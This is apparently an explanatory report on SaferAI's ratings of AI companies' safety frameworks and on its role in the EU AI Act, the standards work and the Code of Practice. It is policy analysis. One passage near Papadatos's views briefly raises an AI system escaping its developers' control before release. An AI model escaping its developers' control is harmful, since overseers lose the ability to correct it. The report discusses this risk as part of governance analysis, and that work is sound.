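Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) the most significant update yet. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind, and added risk reports and a roadmap for its safety work. In the policy's introduction, the company says it aims to ensure that its models do more good than harm for the world, and an appendix sets out its commitments related to competitors.

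Anthropic mainly argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, the world could end up less safe. Defenders of the change also argued that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment, presumably because a company that must stop when it finds a danger has a reason not to find one. They added that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy. All of this is true, but it also supports Campos's original view that a voluntary policy cannot bind a company once keeping it would hurt its business.

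SaferAI responded mildly in its March 2026 paper, noting the loss of the pause commitment but praising Anthropic for explaining itself at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done. It did not score version 3, which came out after the assessment period.

In SaferAI's published weights, the criterion on halting development counts for only 3.25% of the total score, and version 2.2 got half marks on it. If Anthropic lost those marks for dropping the commitment, its score would fall by about 1.6 points. That would put it just behind OpenAI, but it is a small penalty for giving up the promise the first RSP was based on. A company that drops its stopping rule can make up the points with better audits and clearer reporting.

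### What the scores measure

SaferAI's ratings assume that companies follow their published policies. A careful company that publishes little will therefore score badly, while a careless one can score well by promising a lot. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a safety report, although it had committed to sharing its test results. SaferAI also checks whether a company promises a practice, not whether the practice is any good. A company could get high marks for clearly stating a danger threshold that is far too high.

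Companies can also make promises more easily when they are less likely to have to keep them. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that SaferAI regards as the leading developers. Companies that publish no framework receive no score, so the third round leaves out Mistral, which SaferAI had rated "very weak" in 2024, as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The ranking depends on SaferAI's choice of criteria and weights. If governance did not count, OpenAI would lead with 33% to Anthropic's 29%, Meta and Google DeepMind would tie, and G42 would fall from third place to fifth. Every company would still score below 35%.

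SaferAI's ratings also depend on how it judges single sentences. Google DeepMind writes that its safety measures "may be updated if deemed necessary" after monitoring. SaferAI gave the company 75% on one criterion for this sentence, the highest score of any company, because the sentence mentions monitoring so explicitly. Elsewhere, SaferAI quotes the same words as an example of the noncommittal phrasing that puts Google DeepMind behind Meta. SaferAI publishes its reasoning, so readers can find such inconsistencies.

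G42's third place is the most awkward result, because SaferAI helped write G42's framework and then graded it against criteria from SaferAI's own framework, as SaferAI discloses in its paper. The scoring need not be biased, since a policy written with SaferAI's help would naturally contain what SaferAI looks for. But in that case, the score mainly shows that G42 took SaferAI's advice. G42 also raises the peer ceiling. For instance, it scores 90% for having a management committee on risk, while the next best company scores 25%. So some of what SaferAI presents as the industry's own best practice comes from a document SaferAI helped write. Having someone outside SaferAI score G42 would have been a simple remedy.

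Tallinn's investment in Anthropic is a second possible conflict of interest. Chow reported in 2024 that SaferAI's main funders were Tallinn and Founders Pledge, a nonprofit. Other evaluators also rank Anthropic first, including the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. Tallinn co-founded the institute too, but a panel of outside experts does the grading.

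### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI rates Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute rates Google DeepMind well above Meta. The institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Google DeepMind 1.76 and Meta 1.06, and the winter edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), gave them 2.08 and 1.10.

SaferAI attributes the difference to what each organisation measures. The institute also counts factors such as current harms and how much information companies share, which helps Google DeepMind. SaferAI counts only written commitments, and Meta's are more explicit in places. For example, Meta describes step by step how attackers might use its models, and it scores 41% on risk modelling, compared with 13% for Google DeepMind.

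This explains the summer result, when the institute gave both companies a D+ for their safety frameworks. It doesn't fully explain the winter result, when Google DeepMind's framework got a C+ and Meta's still got a D+. In that case, two sets of reviewers judged the same kind of document and disagreed. SaferAI's scores for the two companies differ by only one point, so the safest reading is that it found their policies about equally weak.

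The order at the top has hardly changed since. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic again came first, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, xAI fell from fourth to seventh and Mistral came last. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports a C+ for Anthropic, a C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and failing grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

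### Whether companies respond

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most respected AI researchers, endorsed the ratings in 2024, writing that companies should not "grade their own homework". The companies have been less enthusiastic. Google DeepMind said the 2025 ratings left out much of its safety work, which is true, because SaferAI deliberately assessed only the framework.

There is no good evidence so far that a rating changed a policy. The best candidate is xAI. In October 2024 Campos hoped it would publish something within six months, and it published a draft framework in February 2025. But the deadline for the Seoul commitments, which xAI had also made, fell in the same month, so it might well have published the draft anyway. After the second round, xAI and Google DeepMind both weakened parts of their policies. According to Axios, the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that the largest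 AI companies had weakened key commitments even as their models grew more powerful. Public grades may have slowed this weakening, but they did not prevent it. SaferAI had its most visible influence on G42, through its work as an adviser.

### Looking beyond the policies

In 2026 SaferAI also began to examine claims about particular systems. Papadatos co-wrote an outside review of a safety case from Google DeepMind. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough for a specific use. Reviewers can question its assumptions and check whether the evidence supports its conclusion, which SaferAI does not try to do in its ratings.

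SaferAI also evaluated the risks of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download. Its developer, the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), is one of six companies that pledged to publish a safety framework but had not done so by the third round of ratings, so the ratings leave it out. Testing a model does not require its developer to have a written policy. The capabilities of an open-weight model also matter more, because users can remove its built-in safeguards and the developer cannot take back downloaded copies.

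## SaferAI's part in European and international rules

SaferAI was less than a year old when EU governments reopened the question of whether makers of the most powerful AI models should have any legal duties. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT, and sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. The proposal did not mention foundation models, the large models that other companies build their products on. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the makers of these models, including risk management, documentation and tests by independent experts before release.

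Negotiations over the final text broke down on 10 November 2023 because France, Germany and Italy refused such rules, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) reported that the three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. These codes would at first carry no sanctions (Euractiv, 2023). Rinke's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* quotes the governments' reasoning that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, made the same case in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced. He compared a foundation model to the programming language C, arguing that governments ban malware but don't regulate C just because someone could write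 malware in it.

In the Le Monde article *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle*, Bengio, Chatila, Miailhe and 11 other specialists (2023) replied that this would put nearly the whole burden on companies that build on the models. European manufacturers would have to answer for faults in models that even the designers do not fully understand, while the designers escaped responsibility. Davies (2023), in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, reported a poll in which more than two-thirds of respondents also wanted foundation models regulated, though the poll came from Control AI, which campaigns for such regulation.

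Campos's side in this dispute is easy to infer. In July 2023 he called for "unprecedented safety measures" in an OECD blog post, which is listed on his OECD profile page, *Siméon Campos*. In October he warned governments not to build laws on voluntary company policies. But both texts predate the three governments' paper, and SaferAI does not seem to have published a response to it, so there is no basis for crediting SaferAI with the outcome.

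The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Under the final law, every maker of a "general-purpose AI model" has to document it and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, roughly the scale of GPT-4. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, judged that the three governments had largely succeeded. That seems too harsh, since the law includes binding duties and fines, and the governments had opposed binding duties and immediate sanctions. They did get something like the code of conduct they wanted, though, because the law left the details of those duties to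 a code of practice.

### Harmonised standards and the work of JTC 21

For AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring, the AI Act relies on harmonised standards. These are European technical standards, and once the EU cites one, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, according to The European Files. The two bodies gave the job to a joint committee, JTC 21.

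National standards bodies, such as AFNOR in France, send experts to the committee's working groups, which write the drafts. The national bodies then comment and vote on each draft. The working group revises the text in response to the comments, and the national bodies normally hold a final vote. A published standard gains its legal effect only once the Commission has checked it against the original request and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

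SaferAI's head of standards, James Gealy, co-leads one of these projects, the European standard on AI risk management, according to AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. He also edits ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, an international specification on benchmarking and red-teaming language models. He previously spent 15 years in the American and European space industries, where he trained satellite operators and helped test and launch cargo spacecraft for the International Space Station. Campos's standards work was mainly on risk management for large language models.

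A project leader has more say over a draft than an ordinary member, but can't impose wording that the national delegations reject. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a JTC 21 meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 with about 200 participants from 22 European countries. Trade unions and consumer groups attended in their own right, but SaferAI has no seat of its own, so its people attended as members of national delegations.

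Outsiders cannot see what Gealy asked for or which arguments he lost because, as ETUC notes, ongoing projects are confidential. The European Ombudsman has dealt with a complaint about the committee's transparency and the range of experts on it.

The best public guide to Gealy's views is *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025), which compares companies' frontier safety frameworks with international risk management standards. The frameworks have concrete features that the standards lack, such as capability thresholds and rules about when to test. But they often leave out what the company means by risk, why it chose a threshold, and what a test result implies about the likelihood and severity of harm. The standards cover these matters, but they are abstract, slow to change and not written for frontier AI. The paper's 24 authors, who include Campos, want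 future standards to combine the strengths of both. Their criticism of the companies is a milder version of the one Campos made in 2023, with more credit for what the companies had invented.

A follow-up paper, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), lists unsolved problems at each stage of risk management. Papadatos and Gealy are co-authors. The paper takes its structure from ISO 31000 but uses ISO/IEC Guide 51 for much of its content. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people, which is much closer to what SaferAI means by risk. The paper cites SaferAI's framework as one of several proposals but does not adopt it.

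The European risk management standard is late. In slides from the Copenhagen meeting, Hallensleben (2025), who chairs JTC 21, expected the working groups to deal with most comments in the second quarter of 2026. Formal approval and citation would come after that. The high-risk requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but the slides put a question mark next to that date. On the day of the presentation, the Commission proposed delaying the requirements, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. By late 2026, there was no public sign that the EU had cited the standard.

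Even a finished standard would not achieve most of what SaferAI wants, because it covers AI systems in high-risk uses, not frontier models as such. For now, the Code of Practice covers frontier developers' duties.

### Drafting the Code

The Code of Practice is a voluntary EU code that providers of general-purpose AI models can use to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office organised the work, and 13 independent experts wrote the text. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). More than 1,000 interested parties commented, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). By Campos's count, model developers also had more than ten workshops of their own.

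Nine of the experts, three chairs (including Bengio) and six vice-chairs, were responsible for the safety and security chapter. None came from SaferAI. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Papadatos disclosed that he gave feedback in the public process, as one of over 1,400 participants.

AI companies objected throughout. *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a joint paper by several model developers, acknowledged some clarifications in the second draft but raised many further concerns. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, from the German parliament's lobby register, called parts of that draft too complex, too rigid and beyond what the Act requires. It also argued that such rules would use up limited risk management staff without clear benefit. That concern is fair for a small company, but less so for one that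 spends billions on training models. Shortly before the final version, Mistral, Airbus, ASML and other large European companies asked for a two-year pause, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act*.

Other groups thought the drafts were too weak. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) objected that the drafts required companies to manage only a short list of risks. A developer might conclude that it had no duty to manage other risks, even though the text is based on risk management.

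Although the companies did not get their pause, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, said they had "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Campos most regretted the loss of whistleblower protections, which had appeared in three drafts but were dropped from the last one. He suspected pressure from a large company but said he was not sure. A separate EU law covers whistleblowers, but Campos doubted it would do much here.

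### What the Code requires, and what SaferAI contributed

A signatory first writes a "safety and security framework", which is the Code's name for a frontier safety framework. The company must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks. For each risk, it works out how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. If the risk is above the level the company has defined as acceptable, it must add safeguards and reassess the risk before going ahead.

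The company reports the results to the AI Office in a "model report" for each model. In it, the company has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, how it intends the model to behave, and what outside evaluators found. The report also includes a small random sample of the model's inputs and outputs during tests, so that officials can check the tests without seeing all of the company's data. After release, the company has two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity.

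Much of this resembles SaferAI's framework:

| Subject | SaferAI's framework | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | Known dangers, plus open-ended red teaming | Four fixed risks, plus a search for others |
| Risk models | For the most severe and probable harms | For every systemic risk |
| Acceptable risk | Ideally a yearly probability of a given harm, set by regulators | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, set by the company |
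| Estimates | Numbers where possible | Numbers, ranges or words |
| Safeguards | A KCI threshold for every KRI threshold | Goals, with a free choice of means |
| Governance | Risk owners, chief risk officer, board, auditors | Risk ownership, support and monitoring, oversight, assurance |

The resemblance does not show that the Code's ideas came from SaferAI. SaferAI published its framework in February 2025, after the first two drafts of the Code. That same month, Campos and Touzet praised those drafts for "promising advances towards sound risk management procedures", so the drafts already took this general approach. A simpler explanation is a common source, since Campos said that the Code follows the traditional risk management cycle, which chemical plants, airlines and nuclear operators all use in some form. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of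 Practice* (2026) likewise compares the Code's governance rules with best practice in other safety-critical industries.

SaferAI may still have influenced particular passages through its comments or in private conversations. The most likely ones are those on risk modelling and risk estimation, because SaferAI specialises in both and most companies had neglected them. But no public document appears to link any wording in the Code to SaferAI, and Campos did not claim authorship. He said the Code had "largely improved upon" SaferAI's framework, a comment on quality that doesn't show whether either borrowed from the other.

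The two texts differ most on Campos's original complaint. The Code requires a company to state what risk it considers acceptable, which the first RSPs did not do. But the company still chooses the level, and it can express its estimates in words rather than numbers. Papadatos accepted this for the time being because the science is immature, but wanted regulators to set explicit limits later.

He also thought the Code does not cover models that a company uses only internally, although a system that escapes its developers' control might well do so before release. He doubted that fines would deter companies that already spend far more than they earn. Even so, he called the Code a "massive step in the right direction".

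Campos expected the Code to improve the best companies more than the worst. He thought careless companies would do the minimum and the EU alone would struggle to stop them. But careful companies would have to develop methods nobody had needed before, which others could then copy. He also liked the security goal, which he read as requiring protection against all non-state thieves, including a company's own employees. Anthropic, which signed the Code, had dropped some insiders from the threats it committed to protect against only two months before the Code came out.

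In August 2025, METR (2025), formerly ARC Evals, updated a template for company frameworks that draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter. The template covers risk identification, analysis and acceptance in turn. METR was behind the policies that Campos had attacked, and it was now offering companies a version of the procedure he had recommended, though it took this from the Code rather than from SaferAI's framework.

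### Signatures and enforcement

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that it does. Papadatos wrote that following the Code brings a "presumption of conformity". This slightly overstates the Code's legal force, because the Act lets companies rely on the Code as evidence but reserves the formal presumption for harmonised standards. If the EU adopts such a standard for general-purpose models, the standard could take over the Code's role, which is one reason for SaferAI to stay involved in the standards bodies.

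The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026). The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027.

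In August 2025 Campos guessed that companies would have to meet about three-quarters of the commitments by mid-2026. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI set out in July 2026 how its practices fit the Code, but that is the company's own description. The rules on internal governance, which Campos considered the biggest change from existing practice, still needed explaining at the end of October 2026, when the European Commission published its report with a detailed checklist for them.

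Martino Lena argues that these powers don't solve the AI Office's main difficulty. She says developers still decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose that they made these choices. She proposes a public list of such decisions so that officials can compare companies. Risk estimates could also help with comparison, but Campos expected that the public would not see them, at least at first. Outsiders then couldn't check the part of the Code closest to SaferAI's own work.

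SaferAI now has a more direct way to influence enforcement. In February 2026, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) announced that the AI Office had hired a group of organisations to study how AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The three main members are SaferAI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and FAR.AI, which leads the group. Over three years they will build risk models, propose thresholds and test frontier models. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, has funded SaferAI in the past.

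This is stronger evidence of influence than a seat on a committee, because the AI Office is paying for the kind of work SaferAI does. The Code also requires companies to keep up with the "state of the art" in several areas, and Campos thought the AI Office could turn good research into a requirement within 8 to 12 months. It is too early to say whether this has happened with any of SaferAI's research. If it does, SaferAI will have helped a regulator set limits for companies that SaferAI also rates and, in at least one case, has advised.

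### The OECD, the United States and the AI summits

SaferAI's international record consists mostly of memberships. According to Manifund, it has been involved in an OECD task force on the Hiroshima process, which the G7 countries began in 2023 to agree on principles for advanced AI. The G7 leaders endorsed a code of conduct for developers, and the OECD then designed a voluntary framework for companies to report publicly on how they follow it. The framework launched in February 2025, according to AI CERTs. SaferAI's work on the task force has had no visible effect on the framework.

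Manifund also mentions the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the American standards agency NIST set up in 2024 to support its AI Safety Institute. The consortium had more than 200 members at launch, including most of the large AI companies, so membership is weak evidence of influence. In June 2025 the US government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus from safety towards competitiveness and national security. The consortium's later history is unclear, and there is no public record of anything SaferAI achieved through it.

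At the AI summits, SaferAI was mainly a critic. The Paris summit of February 2025 was supposed to follow up on the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul, but the official programme left this out. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Campos and Touzet called the summit a setback for managing AI risk worldwide. They complained that France had also sidelined the scientists behind the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on AI risks.

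They supported a proposal from an Oxford report to split future summits into two tracks, one for frontier AI and one for AI's public benefits. If that failed, governments could create a new forum. Their model was the 1955 Geneva conference on nuclear energy, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed civilian uses, which made it easier to talk about the dangers. Britain had refused to sign the Paris declaration, partly because it said too little about national security, so they also saw room for a British and European "AI risk management bloc", which has not formed.

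Britain's technology ministry did hire SaferAI later that year, paying it £63,542.92 to review how the country's AI Security Institute assesses risk, according to a contract notice, DSIT's *Justification* (2025). The ministry awarded the contract without a competition, on the grounds that only SaferAI could do the work for technical reasons. The notice shows that at least one government valued SaferAI's expertise, but neither the review's findings nor any changes the institute made because of them seem to be public.
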